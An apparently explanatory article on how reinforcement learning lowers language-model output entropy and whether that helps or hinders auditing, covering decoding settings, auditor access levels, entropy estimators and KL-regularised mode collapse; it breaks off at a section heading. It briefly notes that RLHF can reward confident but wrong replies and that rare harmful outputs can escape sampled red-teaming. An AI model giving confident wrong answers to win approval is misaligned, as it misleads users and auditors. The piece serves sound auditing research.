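# Does lower output entropy after reinforcement learning make language models easier or harder to audit?

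## How language models are sampled, fine-tuned and audited

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The choice is usually random, so the same question can get different answers. Output entropy measures how spread out the probability is across possible outputs, and it is zero when one output is certain.

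Most models in public use are trained further, or fine-tuned, after learning from raw text. Fine-tuning often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuned models tend to give less varied answers than the models they started from, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras describe in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

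This narrowing could make a model easier or harder to audit, that is, to investigate for what it does or might do. It could make auditing easier because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time is predictable, so a few samples should tell an auditor most of what there is to know. It could make auditing harder if it makes undesired behaviours very rare without removing them. Ordinary sampling and red-teaming (a deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave badly) would then miss these behaviours, while a model with millions of users would go on producing them.

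### Sampling and decoding settings

A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on everything before it:

$$P(x_1 \dots x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

These products shrink quickly as replies get longer. If every token in a 200-token reply has probability 0.9, the reply has a probability of about seven in ten billion. Researchers therefore mostly work with the logarithm, called the log-probability, which is about −21 for that reply. So even a very predictable model will rarely repeat a long answer word for word, although it may repeat the meaning every time.

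The network's raw output is a score for each token, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits $u$ into probabilities, and it has one adjustable setting, the temperature $t$:

$$p(\text{token } l) = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(u_{l'}/t)}$$

At temperature 1, the software samples tokens from the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, in which the software always picks the most likely token, without randomness. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

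Suppose a user asks for something a model should refuse, and the reply can begin with one of five tokens. The numbers below are invented, and the software applies temperature before truncation.

| First token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 70% | 87.2% | 89% | 100% |
| Sorry | 20% | 10.8% | 11% | 0 |
| Sure | 6% | 1.5% | 0 | 0 |
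| That | 3% | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Well | 1% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, about one reply in seventeen starts with "Sure", which is a bad sign in a model that should be refusing. At temperature 0.6, about one in seventy does. Adding top-p sampling at 0.95 to temperature 0.6 eliminates "Sure" entirely, because "I" and "Sorry" already cover 98% of the probability and the cutoff removes every other token. At temperature 1, the same cutoff would keep "Sure", because "I" and "Sorry" cover only 90%. Two common settings that are each fairly mild alone can therefore combine to make an occasional behaviour impossible, without any change to the model.

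Cutting off the tail of improbable tokens makes sampled text more readable. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p truncation, which they called nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after studying text from GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. The text got stuck in loops when they searched for the most probable continuation, and it drifted into nonsense when they sampled from the full distribution. They attributed the nonsense to the tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together come up quite often. An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens, which fits badly because some contexts allow hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one. Truncation also limits what an auditor can find by sampling.

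Studies use different sampling settings, so their figures are not directly comparable. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, even for the base model, whose recommended temperature is 1.0. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 outputs per prompt at temperature 1.0 to look for rare harmful replies. Settings can also change within one project. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) sampled at temperature 1.0 with no truncation during reinforcement learning, then ran most of their evaluations of the resulting chat models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

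### The training stages

Developers usually train a base model first, then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then train on preferences, and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage.

**Base model.** In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and its training score depends only on the probability it gave to the token that came next. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way, then on a smaller set of selected mathematics, code and question-answering data. A base model gives some probability to any plausible continuation of a prompt, including wrong or rude answers.

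Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but applies it to example responses, so the model learns to imitate them. Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before answering, was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples. Other models had written most of the reasoning in those examples.

**DPO or RLHF.** DPO and RLHF both learn from comparisons between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. It trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows how much this relative comparison matters. They took preferred responses from a large model and rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family. Training their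 model only to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older and less direct method. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a three-step version in which developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, train a reward model on human preferences, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the score the reward model gives. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. RLHF therefore rewards predicted human approval. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) stresses that approval can differ from what is good for people, for instance when a reply sounds confident but is wrong.

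**RLVR.** *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model earns a reward only if a program verifies that its answer is correct. In Olmo 3, the mathematics checker returns 1 if the final answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise, the code checker runs tests, and the instruction checker returns 1 only if the response meets every constraint in the prompt. No such program exists for general chat, so another language model grades the response between 0 and 1, which makes "verifiable" a loose description of the stage as a whole.

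In the training step, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the responses scored the same, the group provides no training signal, so the software drops it. Ettinger and colleagues also left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A procedure like this tends to concentrate probability on a few answers, and explaining why requires some mathematics about the reward-maximising distribution.

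Not every developer keeps to this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5, another open model, as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Olmo 3 also has an "RL-Zero" version, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Its Instruct version, built for direct answers, starts SFT from the Think version's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. These differences complicate any claim about what reinforcement learning does to entropy. If a finished chat model's output is less varied than its base model's, any of three or four stages could be the cause, and only comparing the checkpoints in between can show which.

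### Three levels of access

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) describe auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. The auditor may work for the developer or for an outside body. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work with deep access to non-public information. How much an auditor can learn about a model's output distribution depends heavily on the auditor's access.

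At the lowest level of access, the auditor sends prompts and reads sampled replies. Any chatbot user has roughly the same access, though an auditor may also get to choose the decoding settings. To estimate how often the model gives a certain kind of reply, the auditor has to sample repeatedly and count.

At the next level, the auditor also sees log-probabilities. In the example above, an auditor with only text would need dozens of replies to estimate roughly how often "Sure" comes first, while one with log-probabilities could read the 6% from a single query. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe this as a main benefit in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, because evaluators can estimate performance directly and depend less on chance in sampling. However, a reply that starts with "Sure" can still end in a refusal, and a harmful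 one can start with "I", so the probability of one token is only a clue to the probability of a behaviour. Developers also have a reason to withhold log-probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture.

The third level is the full weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), together with earlier checkpoints. Cen and Alur compare sampling to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component as well. Anyone with the weights can compute the log-probabilities, so this level includes the other two. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) list other methods that this access allows, including gradient-based attacks, direct study of the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning to bring out dormant capabilities.

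Much of the literature calls these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but papers define the labels differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues use a definition of grey-box access that can mean access to sampling probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to server logs, system prompts and similar records from whoever deployed the model. That paper counts checkpoints as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues list them under black-box access because an auditor can sample from an old version without seeing inside it. It is therefore safer to check exactly what the auditor had access to than to rely on the label.

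### What auditors want to know

The first thing an audit can measure is typical behaviour, meaning what the model usually does with ordinary requests. A modest number of samples per prompt can be enough for this, provided the prompts resemble real use and the decoding settings match those of the deployed product.

Auditors also want to know how uncertain a model is and whether its confidence can be trusted. Casper, Davies and colleagues describe two ways a model could respond when it is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". It could answer "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth time, or it could answer "probably" every time. They think the second is better in an assistant. An auditor would need to look for the uncertainty in the spread of the samples in the first case, but in the wording in the second, where the samples barely vary.

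The behaviour probability is the chance that one sampled response to a given prompt shows a specified behaviour. Angell and colleagues call it query risk when the behaviour is a harmful reply. They point out that even very small probabilities matter at scale, since a model with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, will produce about one such output daily. Most safety evaluations draw one or a few responses per prompt, which they argue can give a false sense of security. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor fixes the claim to test and the acceptable error rates, then calculates how much evidence is needed. Rare behaviours often require more samples than auditors can practically draw, so researchers have developed rare-event estimators that use probabilities or weights.

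Evaluators also have limited time to sample a model. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Finally, auditors want to know what has changed since the last version. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. A longer evaluation does not entirely solve this, since the model may change during the evaluation and the public may get a different version from the one tested. Comparing versions also requires access to the old one, which developers do not always keep available. Even when both versions are available, they can give identical greedy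 answers to every test question while the probabilities behind those answers differ greatly.

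## What output entropy measures

Greedy answers can hide such differences, but entropy takes the whole distribution into account. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, it is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

The surprise of an outcome with probability $p$ is $-\ln p$, and entropy, $H$, is the average surprise, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is easier to picture as $\exp(H)$, the number of equally likely outcomes that would have the same entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, so $\exp(H)$ is 2. In the earlier refusal example, the five opening tokens have an entropy of 0.89 nats at temperature 1, so $\exp(H)$ is about 2.4. At temperature 0.6, the entropy is 0.45 nats and $\exp(H)$ is about 1.6.

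Researchers use "entropy", or more loosely "diversity", for several properties of a model's output: the spread of probability over the next token, the spread over whole responses, the variety of meanings among responses to one prompt, and the variety of responses across different prompts. Fine-tuning can lower one of these a lot and barely affect another.

### Tokens, whole responses and the branching factor

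Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token at one position. The "policy entropy" that training software logs is usually an average of this quantity over the positions in sampled responses (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026, *Not All Entropy Is Equal*).

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that token entropy can be high even when one token is the clear favourite, if the rest of the probability is spread thinly over many others. If one token has probability 0.9 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the entropy is 1.25 nats, well above the 0.69 nats of a fair coin flip. The paper's alternative measure is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, which is about 0.9 here and zero for the coin flip.

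Whole-response entropy is the entropy of the distribution over complete responses. It equals the sum of the token entropies, each averaged over the ways the response could have gone up to that point:

$$H(Y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[H(Y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $Y$ the response and $N$ its length in tokens. Because the sum grows with length, a model that starts writing longer responses can gain whole-response entropy even if its average token entropy halves. For example, 50 tokens at 0.4 nats each total 20 nats, while 200 tokens at 0.2 nats each total 40.

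To compare responses of different lengths, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, divide by the length and exponentiate:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

The branching factor $B$ is a standard quantity from information theory under a more descriptive name. If the possible responses form a tree that splits at every token, $B$ is the effective number of branches at each split.

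A model with a branching factor close to 1 can still produce many different responses, because the branching factor compounds with each token. A value of 1.2 means 0.18 nats per token. Over 100 tokens, that is 18.2 nats, or $1.2^{100}$, which is about 80 million effective responses. Doubling the branching factor to 2.4 would give about $10^{38}$.

The branching factor is also an average, so it doesn't show where in a response the choices occur. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two models that write two-token responses. The first model picks between two tokens at each step. The second picks among four tokens at the first step and has only one option at the next. Both models have four equally likely responses and a branching factor of 2, but in the second model the first token determines the second.

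### The measured fall in Llama models

Nobody can list every possible response, so Yang and colleagues estimate the branching factor from $M$ sampled ones:

$$\hat{B} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{h(y^{(i)})}{|y^{(i)}|}\right)$$

For a short response, $h$ is the sum of the exact token entropies along it. Computing these means summing over the vocabulary at every step, which takes too much memory for long responses, so for those $h$ is minus the log-probability of the response. This works because the average surprise of the sampled tokens approaches the average token entropy as the response gets longer. When the researchers checked this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimate settled within roughly 20 tokens, and they recommend switching methods somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens.

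Their main experiments compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's open-weight models, at sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters. "Aligned" covers instruction tuning and RLHF together. The tasks were exam questions, story writing, news writing, writing on a topic without using banned words, and continuing strings of random tokens. They sampled 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

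The aligned models' branching factors were generally two to five times lower than those of their base models. At the first few positions they could be ten times lower, falling from about 12 to about 1.2. Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the aligned models had also undergone supervised fine-tuning.

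Branching factors also tend to fall as a response goes on, in both base and aligned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again. They conclude that a model's options narrow as it conditions on more of its own text, and that alignment separately lowers the starting branching factor and steepens the early decline.

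Another experiment suggests that much of the alignment effect comes from a few words. The researchers let the base Llama-3-70B write most of each response, but had the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct supply a single word wherever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these insertions came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped afterwards, though more slowly on exam questions than on general instructions. The researchers take these results as support for the hypothesis that narrow continuations already exist in the base model and that alignment steers responses into them, often through stock openings such as "Sure". The evidence is suggestive, because neither model would have written these mixed responses alone.

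These figures depend on the decoding settings and on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. At temperature 0.6 on science exam questions, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the aligned version. If those rates held over 100 tokens, this small difference would give the base model about ten times as many effective responses. A tokenizer with longer tokens tends to give a lower branching factor for the same text, so Yang and colleagues advise comparing raw values only within a model family.

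### Wording and meaning

The 80 million effective responses in the earlier example might include conflicting answers, or they might all be rewordings of the same answer. The branching factor is the same in both cases. Semantic diversity is how much the sampled answers to one prompt differ in meaning rather than wording.

If every response belongs to exactly one meaning $Z$, whole-response entropy splits exactly into two parts:

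$$H(Y \mid x) = H(Z \mid x) + H(Y \mid Z, x)$$

The term $H(Z \mid x)$ is the entropy of the meanings, and $H(Y \mid Z, x)$ is the average entropy of the wordings within a meaning. The table applies this to three invented models answering a yes-or-no question.

| Possible responses, all equally likely | Whole-response entropy | Entropy of meanings | Entropy of wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty paraphrases of "yes" | 3.00 nats | 0 | 3.00 nats |
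| "Yes" or "No" | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Twenty paraphrases of "yes" and twenty of "no" | 3.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 3.00 nats |

The model with twenty paraphrases of "yes" has more than four times the entropy of the one that outputs only "Yes" or "No", but it never changes its answer. If fine-tuning trained the model with forty responses to use a single wording for each answer, its entropy would fall by 81%, but it would contradict itself just as often. An auditor who saw only the fall in entropy could easily conclude that the model had become consistent.

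Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, estimate the entropy of meanings. They sample ten answers, group those that entail each other ("Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one) and compute the entropy over the groups. They used this semantic entropy to predict which answers were wrong, across 30 combinations of model and task. Given one wrong and one right answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed over exact wordings.

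The result depends on which answers are treated as having the same meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Auditors also have to choose how to group replies. Sorting them only into refusals and compliance, for example, would make very different kinds of harmful compliance look identical.

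Yu and colleagues use a finer split for models trained with RLVR, separating correct from incorrect solutions and then grouping the valid correct ones by strategy. Total entropy can fall because the model makes fewer mistakes, because it settles on one way of writing out a solution, or because it abandons strategies that also worked. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with each of six RLVR methods, and the results ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. One method drove token entropy almost to zero early in training, but its models solved 61% and 71% of a set of mathematics problems. In all 12 trained models, token entropy was higher in failed solutions than in successful ones, which fits the idea that training lowers entropy partly by reducing errors.

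Models with higher token entropy can produce less diverse outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct solution acts as the teacher. On science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy, but extra attempts helped them less. Given 16 attempts per question, they solved between 75% and 79% on average, while the models from reinforcement learning solved about 84%. In a separate path-finding task, a model rewarded for trying different routes explored more kinds of route than one trained without that reward, but their token entropy was nearly the same.

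Many studies measure semantic diversity without sorting responses into groups. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and average the distances between pairs. Karouzos and colleagues also measure how varied the wording is. On creative-writing prompts, the finished, fine-tuned Olmo 3 Think model used more varied wording than the base model, but its stories were more alike in meaning. The wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding score fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

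Embedding distance can also miss disagreement, because "the policy is fair" and "the policy is unfair" are similar sentences. Karouzos and colleagues therefore ran a classifier that checks whether two responses contradict each other. On questions about contested values, the Think model's embedding diversity was 78% below the base model's, but its responses still contradicted each other more than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether this came from a real range of opinions or from incoherence. Either would matter to an auditor, who would have missed it by looking only at the embedding score.

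*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) proposes a diversity measure that does not need embeddings or categories. A separate base model processes the responses in sequence, and the measure is how surprising the last response remains given the earlier ones. Repetitive responses soon become predictable, but random noise stays surprising, so the researchers multiply the score by how plausible each response is by itself. On one benchmark of human-written responses, the measure separated high-diversity from low-diversity sets with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for the best embedding method. The plausibility correction would also matter for raw entropy, since a model that produced random tokens would have the highest entropy.

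### Diversity across prompts

All the measures so far describe responses to a single prompt. A model can also vary, or fail to vary, from one prompt to the next. If $X$ is a randomly chosen prompt, the entropy of responses pooled over all prompts is

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X; Y)$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy within a prompt and $I(X; Y)$, the mutual information, measures how much the response depends on the prompt. A model that gives one fixed answer to each of 1,000 equally likely questions, different every time, has no entropy within a prompt and ln 1,000 or 6.9 nats across prompts. A model that answers all 1,000 with the same twenty paraphrases of a refusal has 3.0 nats within each prompt and 3.0 nats overall, because the prompt makes no difference.

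An auditor could learn almost everything about the model that always refuses from one prompt. For the model with 1,000 fixed answers, one sample shows how it responds to that prompt but gives no information about its responses to other prompts. Low entropy within prompts therefore reduces the number of samples an auditor needs per prompt, but not the number of prompts worth testing.

Diversity within prompts and diversity across prompts can fall together. Karouzos and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues' finding that RLHF reduced both, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) specifies that the evidence for both reductions comes from summarisation.

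### Why estimates from few samples come out too low

An auditor who sees only text has to estimate entropy from observed frequencies. The simplest method, called the plug-in estimate, uses these frequencies as the probabilities in the entropy formula. On average, the result is too low. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) explains this bias using Jensen's inequality. The observed frequencies are right on average, but entropy is a concave function of them, so their random errors lower the average estimate.

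For example, suppose a model says "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and we sample it twice. Half the time the two answers match and the entropy estimate is 0, and otherwise they differ and the estimate is 0.69 nats. The average estimate is 0.35 nats, half the true value.

Counting also can never give an estimate above $\ln n$ from $n$ samples. Ten samples from the model with twenty paraphrases give at most 2.3 nats, although the true entropy is 3.0. The problem is much worse for longer replies. Fifty samples of a 100-token reply with 18 nats of entropy will usually all differ, so the estimate will be $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats, the same as if the true entropy were 180 nats.

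The oldest correction, the Miller–Madow estimator, adds a term for the missing entropy:

$$\hat{H}_{\text{MM}} = \hat{H}_{\text{plug-in}} + \frac{K-1}{2N}$$

In this formula, $K$ is the number of possible outcomes and $N$ is the number of samples. Applying it to the yes/no model raises the average estimate from 0.35 to 0.60 nats. But an auditor rarely knows how many different answers a model could give. Under the formula, the bias also grows with $K$, so plug-in estimates tend to miss more of a base model's entropy than of a fine-tuned model's. This makes the fall in entropy between them look smaller than it is.

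More recent methods try to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the outcomes that have not appeared in the sample. Good and Turing's classic estimate is the share of draws whose outcome appeared exactly once. If seven of ten answers share a meaning and each of the other three has its own, the estimated missing mass is 3/10. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) reviews several estimators built on this idea and proposes another for small samples. It notes that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general, and that estimates from low-bias methods can vary a lot from one sample to the next.

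Semantic entropy has the same problem, since most studies compute it from about ten answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared ten-sample estimates with a reference that used 100 samples and the models' own probabilities, for five instruction-tuned models on four question-answering datasets. The plug-in estimate was too low on average, and a correction for unseen meanings reduced the error in all 20 model-dataset combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.68 to 0.80.

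These corrections help least with a model whose answers rarely vary in meaning. If all ten sampled answers have the same meaning, no meaning has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. The corrected entropy is then also zero, even if the model gives an answer with a different meaning 2% of the time.

Estimating entropy from log-probabilities avoids the ceiling on counting. The average of $-\ln P(y)$ over sampled responses has the true entropy as its expected value, even for a small sample. A small sample can still give a low estimate, because it may miss improbable responses, which contribute large values. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, their entropy estimate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept rising, and they advise treating absolute branching factors as lower bounds. They consider ratios between models more reliable,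 because the shortfall is similar for models with similarly large ranges of output. Base and aligned models don't quite meet this condition, so the true drop from base to aligned model could be larger than the measured one.

### What truncated decoding removes

Drawing more samples cannot recover outputs that the decoding settings exclude. Yang and colleagues compute entropy from the probabilities that remain after top-p truncation. With their setting of 0.9, the refusal example keeps only "I" and "Sorry", and its entropy falls from 0.89 to 0.53 nats. In the example with one token at probability 0.9 and 10,000 equally likely others, only the first token remains, so the entropy falls from 1.25 nats to zero.

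Entropy computed after truncation describes what users will see if a company deploys the model with the same cutoff. It is unsuitable for an open-weight model, which anyone can run at any setting, or for a product whose settings may change later. An auditor with the weights can compute token entropies from the full distribution, regardless of how the responses were sampled. An auditor who sees only text from a truncated deployment cannot tell whether the model gives zero probability to an answer that never appears or the software discards that answer every time.

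## Why reinforcement learning concentrates probability

Decoding settings hide responses without changing the model, whereas training changes the probabilities themselves. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward of a model's responses to a prompt,

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward. Moving probability from one response to a higher-scoring one always raises this average. If a single response scores highest, the best possible model gives that response every time and has zero entropy. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that it is unavoidable when training maximises reward and nothing else.

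An RLVR checker gives a reward of 1 to every correct solution, so a model that spreads its probability over a thousand correct solutions gets the same reward as one that always writes the same correct solution. Since the reward does not favour either model, how much training concentrates probability depends on the initial model and how it is updated.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

The penalty that developers often add for moving away from the starting model (the reference model) is the KL divergence between the two, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight:

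$$J_\beta(p) = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the best $p$, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $p_{\text{ref}}$ and substituting it into the penalty cancels the rewards and leaves

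$$J_\beta(p) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. Korbak and Perez interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

A large $\beta$ keeps the optimum close to the reference model, while a small $\beta$ moves nearly all the probability to the top-scoring responses. The table shows this for an invented mathematics question with three possible responses, where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

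| | Correct, usual method | Correct, unusual method | Wrong | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 2% | 68% | 0.70 nats |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 52.6% | 3.5% | 43.9% | 0.82 nats |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 93.74% | 6.25% | 0.01% | 0.23 nats |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 93.75% | 6.25% | about 8 × 10⁻⁴² % | 0.23 nats |

At $\beta = 1$ the entropy goes up, because the reference model was usually wrong and the reward moves probability away from its most likely answer. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise entropy where the starting model gives a wrong answer high probability.

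### Full support and a single peak

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model keeps only one or a few kinds of output. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so the optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce, including undesired ones. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) starts from the same formula but appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that common settings specify a target with a single peak, so even perfect training would produce a model with little diversity.

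Both results hold because full support only rules out a probability of exactly zero, so a response can be possible but extremely unlikely. In the last row of the table, the wrong answer still has a non-zero probability, but someone who sampled the model a billion times a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly never see it.

The argument for a single peak uses the ratio between two responses' probabilities at the optimum:

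$$\ln \frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \ln \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

A small $\beta$ magnifies differences in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a reward gap of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The last term is then 100, so the better response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an otherwise equal one.

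When rewards are equal, the last term is zero whatever the penalty weight $\beta$, so the ratio stays as it was in the reference model. In the table, the usual method remains 15 times as likely as the unusual one in every row. This peak comes from the reference model. If that model had spread its probability evenly over many correct solutions, the optimum would do the same. With right-or-wrong rewards, the objective preserves any existing imbalance among correct answers, so the title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is a slightly strong description. Both the 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference version of the paper describe the single peak as a tendency under common settings.

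The higher-reward response can also be the rarer one, in which case $\beta$ determines which response dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a common response with reward 0.75 and a rarer one with reward 1, with reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula gives them equal probability at a $\beta$ of about 0.13, and the trained model switched from the common response to the rarer one between 0.15 and 0.10.

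Many developers leave out the penalty in RLVR, as the Olmo 3 team did. Nothing in the objective then preserves the reference model's ratios.

### When several answers are equally good

Training can also fail to reach the optimum of its objective. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned full reward if the format was correct, and $\beta$ ranged from 0.001 to 0.03. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio between the two numbers, so the runs that ended up giving only 2 cannot have reached it.

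*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes a feedback loop that can produce this kind of collapse. In its simplified model, training adjusts one logit per outcome. Each step changes that logit in proportion to the outcome's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. For the reference model in the table, the average reward is 0.32, so both correct responses have an advantage of 0.68. Per unit of training, the logit rises by about 0.20 for the usual method (0.30 × 0.68) and about 0.01 for the unusual one (0.02 × 0.68). The usual method therefore becomes even more likely relative to the unusual one, although both earn the same reward.

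Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that collapse is inevitable under any optimisation algorithm. The advantages shrink towards zero as wrong answers disappear, so the drift slows. Another update rule, the natural policy gradient, multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its advantage, which leaves the ratio between equally good answers unchanged. Real training is also noisy because it samples only a few responses per prompt. This noise can shift the probabilities in either direction, which may be why some of the runs settled on 2.

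Both teams tested corrections to the reward. Sinha and colleagues divided each response's reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group of responses. On a grid with four equally good goals, ordinary training put most of the probability on one goal, even with an entropy bonus, while the corrected version covered all four. GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward of good responses that are rare in the reference model. In the 1-or-2 task, many of these runs produced the two numbers almost equally often. The benefit was less clear in open-ended chat. Two versions of the correction increased the number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.96 to 4.14 and 4.62, but embedding diversity was no higher than after ordinary training and stayed below the base model's.

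### How updates change token probabilities

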